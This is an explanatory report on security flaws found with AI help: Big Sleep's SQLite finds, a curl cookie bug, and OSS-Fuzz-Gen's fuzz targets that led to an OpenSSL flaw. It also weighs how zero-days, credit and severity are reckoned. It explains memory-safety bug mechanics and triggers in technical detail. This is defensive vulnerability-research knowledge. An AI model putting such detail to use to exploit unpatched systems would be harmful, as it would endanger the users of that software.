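# Real-world software vulnerabilities found with the help of AI: the documented cases

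## What a zero-day is and what "found with AI" can mean

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to cause harm, for instance by reading or altering private data or stopping the program. Developers usually learn of vulnerabilities from people who read the code closely or from automated tests that make the program crash. Since late 2024, companies, independent researchers and competition teams have also reported that AI systems found, or helped find, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including operating systems, web browsers and databases. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code.

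The first well-known case came in October 2024, when Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google Project Zero (Google's vulnerability research team) and Google DeepMind, found a flaw in the SQLite database engine. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a debugger, over many steps. By April 2026, a team at the AI company Anthropic had reported that one of its models identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities in about a month (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Claims like these are hard to compare because writers use "zero-day" in two senses and "found with AI" in at least four.

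### Two senses of zero-day

In the broad sense, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about when someone finds it, so they have had zero days to repair it. Carlini and colleagues use the word this way. The Storage Networking Industry Association's dictionary entry *zero-day vulnerability* also covers any flaw unknown to the vendor, whether or not malware has exploited it.

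The narrow sense of "zero-day" requires an attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of such attacks, counts a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to the attack itself, defining a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

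The number of zero-days depends greatly on which sense is used. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 across all vendors in 2025, while Anthropic's thousands came from a small team using one model. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Nearly all the documented AI finds are zero-days only in the wide sense, because researchers found the flaw and told the developers, and no attacker is known to have used it. An exception is a flaw that attackers tried to exploit in 2026, apparently with AI help, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

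### The life of a report

A flaw in curl shows what normally happens between discovery and publication. curl is a free tool and code library that many programs use to fetch data over the internet. On 11 August 2025, the project received a report from Google's Big Sleep about how curl handled cookies, the small pieces of data that websites ask visitors' software to store.

A website can mark a cookie as secure, and an unencrypted site must not then replace it. curl's public notice *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) describes a flaw in this protection caused by a faulty comparison of two cookie paths. In one unusual situation, the code read past the end of a one-byte block of memory. Depending on what lay beyond that byte, curl might crash or wrongly let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie.

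The report then went through several stages.

1. Private report. curl took such reports through HackerOne, a website where only a few trusted people could read them. Seven people made up the security team in September 2025, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).
2. Triage. A member of the team acknowledges the report, and the team works out whether the problem is real, new and serious enough to act on. If the team rejects a report, it explains why.
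3. CVE number. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a public list with one numbered record for each vulnerability. curl may assign its own numbers, and it reserved CVE-2025-9086 on 16 August.
4. Fix. Stenberg wrote the patch.
5. Advance warning. On 5 September the team alerted the organisations that package software for Linux users, so that they could prepare their own updates.
6. Release and advisory. On 10 September, 30 days after the report, curl published the repaired version 8.16.0 together with the advisory, which sets out the cause, the affected versions and the remedy.

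Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of silence before publication, called an embargo, protects users but keeps many finds out of the public record.

The CVE record followed on 12 September. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require an organisation that has disclosed a flaw with a CVE number to publish its record within 72 hours. A record can change long afterwards. The advisory gives 7.31.0 as the first affected version of curl, but the September 2026 edition of the record, the CVE Program's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), gives 8.13.0. By then Siemens had also added a list of its affected industrial network equipment to the record.

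The two documents also differ on how severe the flaw is. curl rated it Low, because an attacker would need to control an unencrypted site with the same name, or intercept the traffic, and could not choose what lay in memory beyond the byte. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave it 7.5 out of 10, or High, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CISA rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network and the possible crash as a severe loss of availability. It recorded no harm to data integrity, although overwriting the cookie would be such harm. curl refuses to use CVSS, which it considers broken.

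curl has since changed its procedure. The project now asks people to submit flaws of Low or Medium severity in its public issue tracker, so a report like this one would probably be open to everyone from the start.

### Memory-safety flaws and how testers catch them

The curl bug is a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such flaws are common in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. The curl bug was an improper read, but two other forms matter more to attackers.

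An out-of-bounds write happens when a program stores data beyond the space it has reserved. If a program reserves space for an eight-character username and then copies in eleven characters, the last three overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the value that records whether the user is an administrator.

A use-after-free happens when a program frees a block of memory but keeps using it. For example, a chat program might free the memory for a window when the user closes it, while a timer elsewhere in the program still holds the old address. Another part of the program then stores a password in that block. When the timer goes off, it writes over the password as if the window were still there. According to Charrier and colleagues, memory-safety problems, mainly these two, made up about 35% of the flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2025.

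Fuzzing is the standard automatic way to look for vulnerabilities. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For an image viewer, it might start from a few ordinary pictures, alter bytes at random, and keep any altered picture that makes the viewer run code it had not run before.

A fuzz target, also called a harness, is a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the program. A target for the image viewer might have a single important line, which passes the bytes to the function that decodes a picture. If the viewer also has code for reading captions and no target calls it, that code will stay untested even after years of fuzzing.

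A crash check, usually AddressSanitizer, supplies the evidence. AddressSanitizer builds extra checks into the program and marks the memory around each block, and any block the program has given back, as forbidden. In the username example, the ninth character would fall into forbidden memory, and the program would stop at once and report the exact line. Without the check, the program might keep running with a damaged administrator marker and show no sign of trouble.

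This matters for AI finds because language models can produce convincing descriptions of bugs that do not exist. A report of a vulnerability that isn't one is called a false positive. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier Anthropic model had found. All of them were real, which Carlini and colleagues credit to AddressSanitizer. They say they concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly because these are easy to check. The published record may therefore lean towards bugs that a machine can confirm, and away from those that a person has to judge, such as a logic mistake in a login page, which doesn't cause a crash.

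Even a confirmed crash may not count as a vulnerability. Under its policy, curl will probably not treat a crash as a security problem if a malicious server can cause the crash but nothing worse, since such a server can already do plenty of harm by stalling. The policy also excludes bugs in test code and in unreleased versions.

### Four kinds of AI contribution

The phrase "found with AI" covers work that ranges from assistance to something close to an independent search.

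When AI plays a small role, a language model reads a library's functions and writes fuzz targets, the code that feeds inputs into those functions. An ordinary fuzzer then runs this code with many inputs and finds the crash. The model's code lets the fuzzer test a part of the program that earlier tests missed, but the model may never have identified the bug.

A model can also read code that a person selected. A researcher picks one file or a few hundred lines, often because they suspect something is wrong there, and asks the model to look for a flaw. The model may well spot the mistake, but the researcher has already narrowed down a project of perhaps millions of lines and must still check every answer.

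Variant analysis starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and looks for a similar one nearby. The Big Sleep team used this method to find the SQLite flaw. It gave its agent recent changes to the SQLite code and asked it to look for related problems in the current version, reasoning that "there is probably another similar one somewhere". The agent explored the code and ran the program by itself, but the team had told it roughly what to look for.

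A model works most independently when it has tools and a whole project to search. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and asked the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to test for suspected bugs. A last copy checked whether the bug in each report was real and worth attention. The software that gives a model tools, divides the work and filters the answers is called a scaffold.

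People still chose the project, built the scaffold, paid for the runs and hired specialists to check the reports before any developer saw them. When Carlini and colleagues write that the model worked without human intervention, they mean from the first instruction to the finished report.

### Six questions for every case

A credit line does not reveal which of these arrangements produced a flaw. Six questions help to pin it down:

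1. Who chose the target?
2. What hints did the system have?
3. How many attempts lay behind the find?
4. Who verified the result?
5. Who rated its severity?
6. Would a simpler tool have found it?

For the curl cookie flaw, the advisory and the CVE record cover only the questions of verification and severity. curl's own team accepted the report, and both curl and CISA rated the flaw's severity. The documents name Big Sleep as the finder but don't include who directed it at curl, what material it started from, how often it ran or whether anyone tried a fuzzer on the same code.

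The number of attempts is the figure most easily left out. In a hypothetical case, a team tests a video player with 400 source files by running one agent on each file, at 50 dollars a run, and one of the 400 finds a serious flaw. The successful run cost 50 dollars, but the search cost 20,000. Only the larger figure is useful for planning a similar search, because nobody knew beforehand which file held the flaw.

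Even 20,000 dollars may be too low. If each run has a 1 in 400 chance of success, a second team that pays for 400 runs on similar software has a chance of (399/400)^400, or about 37%, of finding nothing. If 30 of the failed runs also produced plausible but mistaken reports, a specialist who spent two hours on each would need 60 hours to dismiss them, and the cost of the AI runs doesn't include that time.

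The invented prices are close to real ones. Carlini and colleagues spent under 20,000 dollars on a thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system, and the run that found their most critical bug there cost under 50 dollars. They note that the smaller number makes sense only in hindsight. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. An attempt count can refer to runs, files or candidate reports, so it means little until the unit is clear.

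Carlini and colleagues had outside specialists assess severity in 198 of the model's reports. The specialists agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. These reviewers were working under contract to Anthropic, and their agreement is limited evidence of how the developers of each program would rate the same flaws, as the disagreement over curl suggests.

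The evidence on whether AI outperforms simpler tools is mixed. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of heavy fuzzing had missed. But Google Project Zero thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. A fair comparison would give the fuzzer a similar budget and a test harness that reaches the same code.

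## Google's Big Sleep agent and the SQLite flaws

Google's own experiment on SQLite, a database engine that many other programs include, led it to doubt whether an agent could beat a purpose-built fuzzer. The work began as Naptime, a framework that gave language models tools for vulnerability research and improved on the best published results in CyberSecEval2, a set of security tests from Meta. Naptime became Big Sleep when Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind began collaborating.

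The Big Sleep team had been measuring its progress on small programs with known flaws, and SQLite was its first extensive test on real software. Team Atlanta, a competitor in a US government contest, had found a less serious SQLite bug earlier in 2024, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a worse one.

### A column number of minus one

SQLite can treat things other than stored data as tables, which it calls virtual tables. One of them, generate_series, produces a run of numbers as a table with the columns value, start, stop and step. Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, it passes that table's code a list of the query's conditions so the code can plan an efficient search. Each entry's iColumn field holds the number of the column that the condition concerns, counting from 0, so start is 1, stop is 2 and step is 3.

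The iColumn field can also be −1, which marks a condition on the rowid, the number SQLite gives each row. This is a sentinel value, a number with a special meaning that appears where an ordinary number would. All code that reads the field has to handle it.

The function seriesBestIndex, which handles the conditions for generate_series, failed to do so:

1. The function subtracts 1 from iColumn, which turns start, stop and step into 0, 1 and 2.
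2. It uses the result as a position in aIdx, a list of seven numbers, and writes an entry there.
3. For a condition on the rowid, the subtraction gives −2, so the function writes two places before the list begins.

The list sits on the stack, the memory where running functions keep their working data, and the stray write damages whatever lies next to the list. In the team's tests, that was a pointer, or stored memory address, that the function uses to step through the conditions. The write replaced the lower 32 bits of the address, and the function followed the damaged address on its next pass. The team judged this probably exploitable, though the memory layout depends on the compiler and its settings. It called the flaw a stack buffer underflow, meaning an out-of-bounds write that lands before the reserved space.

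SQLite's developers had put an assertion a few lines above the write. An assertion stops the program if a condition the programmer expects always to be true is false, and this one required the position to be between 0 and 2. The developers' own testing had never triggered it, and release builds of SQLite leave it out. The Big Sleep team had given its agent a build with assertions switched on, so the program stopped at that line instead of silently damaging memory.

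The assertion also affects how much credit the agent should get. The agent's published summary correctly traces the failed assertion to the −1, but the team found through its own testing that a release build would corrupt memory.

### How the agent reached the flaw

The team chose variant analysis because attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched. It took this as a sign that fuzzing was missing these variants and that searching for them by hand worked well for attackers. It also thought a language model would do better with a known starting point than with an open-ended search.

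The researchers collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to the source code, and manually removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developers' message and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, as the starting point for its search.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models. It started from a commit that made a large change to how SQLite handles conditions shared by several branches of an OR in queries on virtual tables. The agent first hypothesized that SQLite's planning code might now handle some of these conditions wrongly. It tried to check this by adapting a test from the commit, but the test needed an extension that the team's build did not include. The agent worked out the cause from the error message, searched the source code for an available virtual table,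 and picked generate_series.

The agent then wrote a query to reach the planning function that it suspected. The query reached that function, but the program crashed later, in seriesBestIndex, which was only loosely connected to the original commit. The team compared this to manual variant analysis, in which studying one bug often leads a researcher to a different one.

The agent described the problem only vaguely until the crash. It then identified the −1 and wrote a short query to trigger the failure. Its explanation swapped the column numbers of stop and step, but this did not affect the result. The team thought the final summary was almost ready to send. They reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

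The post doesn't report how many commits the team tried or how many runs failed, so the success rate could have been one in ten commits or one in a thousand. The team did run the agent more than once. The post mentions runs in which the model went straight to generate_series and others in which it first looked through the available tables, though some of these may have been repeat runs after the discovery.

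### Would a fuzzer have found it?

The query that triggers the flaw is short, so the team looked into why years of fuzzing had missed it. Part of the reason was how the fuzzers were configured. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source projects, tested SQLite with a harness that left out generate_series. A second harness contained an older copy of seriesBestIndex without the flaw. A third setup, apparently little used, covered the same command-line program that the agent had tested.

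To see whether a fuzzer aimed at the right program would have found the flaw, the team ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on SQLite's command-line program. They followed SQLite's instructions and checked that the starting inputs included the words generate_series and rowid. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. The team then made the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the query that causes the crash.

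Coverage-guided fuzzers may miss this flaw because they keep only the altered inputs that reach new code. The faulty line in seriesBestIndex also runs for ordinary conditions on start, stop and step. A condition on the rowid changes only the column number, so a fuzzer may discard that input as nothing new.

The 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing with AFL were a modest test, equal to about six days on one processor core or less than ten hours on a machine with 16. The team did not publish how much computing the agent used, so the two methods cannot be compared on that measure. AFL is also poorly suited to SQL, the language of database queries, because most random changes to a query produce text that SQLite rejects at once. A fuzzer designed to write valid queries would be a stronger competitor.

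The result shows only that the agent found a flaw that SQLite's existing fuzzing had missed and that a standard fuzzer did not find in a short trial. The team suspected that AFL, which had found many SQLite bugs in 2015, had reached its limit there, and hoped that language models would find different bugs.

### Was it a zero-day, and was it the first?

Like nearly all the documented flaws found with AI, this one is a zero-day only in the broad sense. It is less clear whether the term fits at all, because the flaw never appeared in an official release and so never reached ordinary users.

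Flaws in unreleased code sometimes receive CVE numbers. curl's policy excludes them, but SQLite's table of CVEs includes a 2019 flaw that appeared only in a development version. The September 2025 edition of that table has no entry for the flaw Big Sleep found in 2024.

The flaw was in generate_series, an extension that SQLite's command-line program includes. SQLite's developers do not count flaws in that program or its extensions as bugs in the core library. An application that used only the core library would not have contained the faulty function, even if the mistake had reached a release.

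The release date hardly matters for judging the agent's skill, since the flaw would have been just as hard to find a month later, but it matters a great deal for judging how much harm the find prevented. The team argued that fixing flaws before release leaves attackers no chance to use them. That is a real benefit, but it is hard to measure because other testers might have caught the mistake before the release.

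Google Project Zero said it believed this was the "first public example" of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in popular software. The word "agent" excludes cases in which a model wrote fuzzing code and an ordinary fuzzer found the bug, "memory-safety" excludes logic errors, and "public" excludes anything that companies or attackers kept to themselves.

Google's claim to be first depends mostly on the word "exploitable". Team Atlanta had already found a bug in SQLite, and that find prompted Google's experiment. But the earlier bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and that usually causes only a crash. Google's team judged its own bug likely to be exploitable, but its analysis did not include a working attack.

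### CVE-2025-6965: a flaw that attackers already had

On 15 July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and that hackers had been preparing to use it.

Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, a message to a public security mailing list, quoted Google's technical advisory on the cause of the flaw, which affects queries that calculate aggregates such as totals and averages. SQLite keeps a numbered list of the columns that such a query uses. The code held each position in the list as a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers above two billion, and then stored it as a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. Storing 32,768 as a signed 16-bit integer turns it into −32,768.

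As in the 2024 flaw, SQLite then used a negative number as a position in a list. Builds with debugging checks stop at an assertion, while ordinary builds read and then write memory outside the list. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw by making the program stop with an error when a query has too many aggregate terms. The release notes from SQLite (2025) say the change is meant to avoid "downstream assertion faults", a much milder description than Google's.

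Before Big Sleep began its search, Google's threat intelligence staff had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but "could not immediately identify the vulnerability", a Google spokesperson told The Record for its article *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The staff passed these limited indicators to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to work out which flaw the attackers had. Google would not identify the attackers or describe the indicators.

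Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to study two versions of the source code to see where the flaw was. This suggests that the agent was comparing versions, perhaps because the indicators had narrowed the range, but Google has not confirmed that.

Knowing that a flaw exists gives a searcher a large advantage. In the 2024 experiment, any given commit might not have led to a flaw. In 2025, the team had good reason to believe there was a flaw to find, so it had reason to try again when a run found nothing. The 2025 case is therefore good evidence that the agent can speed up an investigation, but weak evidence of how often it finds flaws without a tip.

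The public CVE record reflects the same division of labour. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Joyce emphasised the agent, saying this was probably the first time anyone had used an AI agent to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild". Both accounts could be true, but they give different impressions of who did the work.

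Outsiders can check little of Google's claim. For the 2024 flaw, the team published parts of the agent's run, the faulty code and a fuzzing comparison. For the 2025 flaw, Google published the technical cause but no record of the agent's run, and it has not released its evidence about the attackers.

Google and SQLite's developers also give different dates for the fix. According to Google's advisory, Google reported the flaw on 28 June 2025 and the developers fixed it on 30 June. The developers date the fix to 27 June and the release containing it, version 3.50.2, to 28 June. Either one set of dates is wrong or Google contacted the developers before it filed the formal report. By both accounts, the repair took a few days at most.

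### How serious was the 2025 flaw?

Joyce called the flaw critical. Google scored it 7.2 out of 10, or High, in the CVE record, assuming that the attack is complex and that the attacker already has some access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same 7.2 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale and 9.8, or Critical, on version 3. The Linux company Red Hat rated it Important rather than Critical in its *CVE-2025-6965* because the conditions for triggering the flaw are fairly restricted.

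SQLite's developers are even more sceptical. They describe the flaw as a read past the end of an array that an attacker could trigger if able to inject arbitrary SQL. They consider very few SQLite CVEs real vulnerabilities, because someone who can already run any SQL can do serious damage without a bug. Most applications write their own SQL and never accept it from untrusted sources.

That is a fair reason for most users not to panic, but it doesn't show that the flaw was harmless. Google's advisory describes a write as well as a read, and a write is generally more useful to an attacker. If Google is right that someone was preparing to exploit the flaw, they had presumably found a target that met the precondition.

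The flaw falls between the two senses of zero-day described in the previous section. Attackers knew of it and developers did not, but according to Google, nobody exploited it before the patch. It would therefore not appear in Charrier and colleagues' count of exploited zero-days.

### What happened on Android

The flaw was found early, but the fix was slow to reach Android's public security update. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), by an outside developer, traces the fix through Android, Google's own phone system. SQLite released 3.44.5, a corrected version of the older branch that Android uses, on 24 July 2025. Android's public security update did not include it until 1 June 2026, 339 days after the original fix.

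Android published that repair under a different number, CVE-2025-48595, which Divested calls the "identical twin" of CVE-2025-6965. On the day of the update, Android warned that attackers might be exploiting CVE-2025-48595 in limited, targeted attacks, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026). CISA added CVE-2025-48595 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. As recently as April 2026, CISA had recorded only a proof of concept for CVE-2025-6965, with no known attacks.

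It is plausible but unproven that CVE-2025-48595 and CVE-2025-6965 are the same flaw. If they are, attackers may have used on phones the flaw that Google said it had stopped them from exploiting. OSV's *ASB-A-430889718* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, connects CVE-2025-48595 to a repair in Android's copy of SQLite. That repair, Android's *Copy 25Q2 sqlite 3.44.5 into 3.44.3 directories*, replaces the whole SQLite version. It includes the fix for CVE-2025-6965 but also corrects other integer errors, including one in a function that joins pieces of text. OSV describes an integer overflow "in multiple locations", so the public record does not show which error the attackers used.

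GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, objected to press reports of a new Android zero-day. The SQLite patch had been public since July 2025, and GrapheneOS had shipped it that September. GrapheneOS said Google gave phone makers the fix only at the end of September, about two months after SQLite released it for the branch that Android uses. The delay was in getting the finished patch onto phones, after the agent's work was over.

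### Other finds and human review

Google has continued to use Big Sleep on other open-source software, and the curl cookie flaw of August 2025 is one result. Joyce wrote that the agent had found multiple flaws in widely used programs but gave no total, and referred readers to a public issue tracker where Google lists the ones it has disclosed.

Google has published little detail about how people check the agent's reports. Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender’s Dilemma* describes Big Sleep as able to identify vulnerabilities autonomously "with human oversight". The phrase does not specify who reviews a report, at what stage, or how many reports reviewers reject. The two SQLite cases show more of what people did. In 2024, people chose the program, sorted the commits, tested the release build and contacted the developers. In 2025, they supplied the lead that started the search.

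Readers can count Big Sleep's published successes in the issue tracker but cannot work out its success rate, because the tracker omits reports that reviewers rejected and flaws still under embargo.

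## AI-written fuzzing code in OSS-Fuzz and the OpenSSL flaw

In another Google project, which began in 2023, language models write fuzz targets and a conventional fuzzer searches for bugs, whereas Big Sleep's agent studied SQLite's code and wrote the query that crashed it. The 2023 project's best-known result is CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that most secure websites rely on.

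### Code that no fuzz target reaches

OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, started in 2016 and covers more than 1,000 projects. According to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), a project's developers write their own fuzz targets and upload instructions for building the program. OSS-Fuzz then builds the program and runs a fuzzer, usually libFuzzer, on each target. Anthropic has also used this collection of projects to test its models.

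According to Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), these targets reached about 30% of the code in an average project. New targets would help, but writing one is slow because the developer has to know which functions to call, in what order, and how to turn random bytes into input those functions accept. Many of the people who maintain open-source projects are volunteers.

Google's team tried having a language model write the missing targets for poorly covered code, which an analysis tool called Fuzz Introspector identified. Coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points in the sample projects. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, where line coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would need at least a day to match that result, and that doing the same for every project in OSS-Fuzz would take several years.

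One of the model's targets for OpenSSL also led the fuzzer to CVE-2022-3602, a flaw that was already public. This showed that a model could write a target that reached a serious bug, but not that the method would find new ones.

### From first draft to crash report

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides a developer's work on a fuzz target into five steps. By November 2024, a language model could do the first four.

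1. Draft the target. The prompt contains the source code of the function to test and of other functions that call it. Google later added type definitions and existing tests, because a model without such details is more likely to invent them.
2. Repair compile errors. The framework passes the compiler's messages back to the model, which corrects the code. One draft had used a data type that did not exist in the library.
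3. Try a short run. An immediate crash suggests a mistake in the target. One target for SQLite tried to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model added a command to create the table.
4. Run for longer and sort the crashes. The model receives the crash report and the relevant code, and has to answer whether the fault lies in the target or in the project.
5. Fix the vulnerability. Google had no results to share for this step in 2024.

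The fourth step shows that a crash is weaker evidence of a bug in the tested code when a model has also written the code that calls it. In one example, AddressSanitizer reported a real use-after-free during a test of Snappy, a compression library. The model correctly traced the error to the fuzz target, which had freed some memory and then passed Snappy the old address.

People still reviewed the crashes before Google reported them. Google thought its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than it had reported, which suggests that review was a bottleneck.

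### Twenty-six vulnerabilities and what lay behind them

By November 2024, the AI-written targets had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January. They reached more than 370,000 lines of code that earlier targets had missed and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities.

OSS-Fuzz had helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in its eight years, so the 26 found with AI-written targets are about 0.2% of the total. That comparison is a little unfair, because human-written targets had been in use for years longer. Google had put the total at over 10,000 in August 2023. If it rose by about 1,000 in the next 15 months, the AI-written targets accounted for less than 3% of the increase.

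Google did not say how many targets the models wrote or how many crashes reviewers rejected, but two smaller experiments give some idea of the failure rate. In January 2024, the framework produced useful targets for 160 of 297 projects, according to its public page, Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*. *Enhancing Java Fuzzing with LLMs* (2024) reports a trial on Java code in which 280 of 592 planned targets compiled and only 102, about one in six of those planned, explored any code.

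Google highlighted a project whose coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434, but the resulting gain of about 7,000% is misleading. The project page identifies it as oneDNN and shows that the old fuzz targets compiled only 210 lines of it. The new targets compiled much more of the library, which inflates the percentage. The largest gain in lines on the same list, 34,493 in the programming-language interpreter mruby, appears as 0% because mruby had no covered lines before.

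### The missing check in OpenSSL

CVE-2024-9143 is in OpenSSL's code for elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods for exchanging keys and signing data. Some elliptic curves use binary fields, whose elements can be written as polynomials with coefficients of 0 or 1. A fixed polynomial, such as x⁴ + x + 1, determines the arithmetic in each field.

OpenSSL stores that polynomial as a row of bits, here 10011. The function BN_GF2m_poly2arr converts the bits into a list of the powers present, here 4, 1 and 0. Another function, BN_GF2m_mod_arr, uses the list to reduce the results of calculations to the right size. It works correctly only if the last power in the list is 0, so the polynomial must have a constant term, the "+ 1" at the end.

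Dukhovni (2024), in *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*, traced the flaw to callers that never checked that the polynomial had a nonzero constant term. A polynomial such as x⁴ + x gives the list of exponents 4, 1 with no final 0, and BN_GF2m_mod_arr could then read and write outside its memory. The old conversion code rejected only zero, while the repaired code rejects every even number, because a number is even exactly when its last bit, the constant term, is 0.

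Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published the fix a month later. Google estimated that the flaw was, "as far as we can tell", about two decades old. An early copy of the file, Sun Microsystems' *bn_gf2m.c*, has a 2002 copyright notice, which fits the estimate but doesn't prove that the faulty lines are that old.

Very few programs could be exposed, because a vulnerable program would have to let an untrusted party supply the polynomial for a binary curve in an unusual format. OpenSSL's advisory (2024) says that the protocols it knows of either refer to curves by name or use a standard format, X9.62, that cannot express a polynomial without a constant term. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity therefore cannot trigger the flaw. Tomas Mraz, an OpenSSL developer, said the project did not know of any vulnerable programs, according to heise online's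 *New OpenSSL vulnerability is dangerous, but very difficult to exploit*.

### Ratings from low to critical

OpenSSL rated the flaw Low and did not issue a special release for it, although the project could not easily rule out that an attacker might run code on a victim's machine. Red Hat's *Bug 2319236 (CVE-2024-9143)* (2024) also lists it as low. But the Linux company SUSE gave it 7.0 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, and CERT-Bund, the German government's computer emergency team, gave it 8.1.

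Kunz (2024) relayed OpenSSL's and SUSE's explanations of their severity ratings in *CVE-2024-9143*, a message to a public mailing list. OpenSSL had considered both the possible damage and the likelihood of an attack, which it judged extremely low. SUSE had used the plain CVSS formula, which takes little account of likelihood.

Scores from the same formula can also differ. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2024-9143* (2024) rates the flaw 4.3 (Medium) on the same version of CVSS. That score assumes an easy attack that does minor damage to data, whereas SUSE assumed a difficult attack that could crash the program.

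In its announcement, Google described OpenSSL as critical software but did not rate the flaw's severity. ReversingLabs, a security company, then wrote that the flaw itself was critical, while Lakshmanan (2024), in The Hacker News, called it medium-severity. For someone running an ordinary web server, OpenSSL's rating is the most useful because it takes into account whether exposed programs are likely to exist. A company that had built unusual software on the low-level functions would have had more reason to worry.

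### Did a language model discover the flaw?

Google called the OpenSSL flaw one of the first in critical software "discovered by LLMs". In the same announcement, it said more carefully that each of the 26 vulnerabilities was found with AI-generated and enhanced fuzz targets. OpenSSL credited Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen, the framework that produced the target.

The argument for crediting the model is that the AI-written fuzz target was the new element. OSS-Fuzz already had the fuzzer, the crash check and plenty of computing time, and Google says the existing targets could not have found the flaw. A person who found a bug by writing a fuzz target would normally get the credit. The way a target calls a function also matters, because the same lines of code can behave differently with other settings or data. In cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, an AI-written target exposed a new vulnerability in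 a function that a human-written target already tested.

Nothing published indicates that the model noticed the missing check. It received a function and wrote code to call it. The fuzzer produced the input that caused the crash, and the crash check detected the memory error. Dukhovni's patch describes the underlying cause. A competent person writing a fuzz target for the same function might well have found the flaw too, and tools that write fuzz targets without a language model already existed. Google did not publish a comparison with either.

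Someone had already reported a closely related issue, according to Dukhovni's notes, and openSUSE's copy of the patch links it to OpenSSL's public issue tracker.

The evidence supports Google's more careful description. The model made the faulty code testable, which the project's developers had not done, but "discovered by LLMs" implies that it also recognised the mistake. The phrase fits Big Sleep better, because its agent worked out the cause of the SQLite crash.

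The OpenSSL case is good evidence that AI can extend fuzzing to neglected code, but weak evidence that a model can find a flaw by reading that code.

### Finds since November 2024

Google's public list has grown slowly. It had reached 30 bugs by October 2025, four more than in the original announcement, and still had 30 in March 2026. Google calls them "bugs/vulnerabilities" on the page, a looser label than the one in the announcement. Nineteen of the 30 are out-of-bounds reads, and OpenSSL's is the only one listed with a CVE number. Seven entries do not name the affected project. The framework may have found more, since Google keeps reports with undisclosed flaws private.

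Other researchers have focused on the quality of the generated code. *SAFuzz* (2026) says OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses are generic and often cause false alarms by passing input the tested function was never meant to accept. *HarnessAgent* (2025) warns that models may invent details or overlook information in the prompt.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes a system called Quartet-Fuzz, which its developers ran on 23 open-source projects. They attributed 44 crashes to faults in the harness and 37 to bugs in the libraries, so more than half of the crashes were false alarms. Further runs with better starting inputs found five more bugs, and 40 remained after the team removed two mistaken reports. The language model cost about 800 dollars, or 20 dollars per bug, excluding the cost of running the fuzzers and the time people spent on the results.

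The four principles are that a harness must contain no bugs of its own, call the library's functions in the expected order, use routes an attacker could reach, and test code that matters for security. The third principle addresses the problem seen in the OpenSSL case, that a flaw can be real even though almost no program exposes it.

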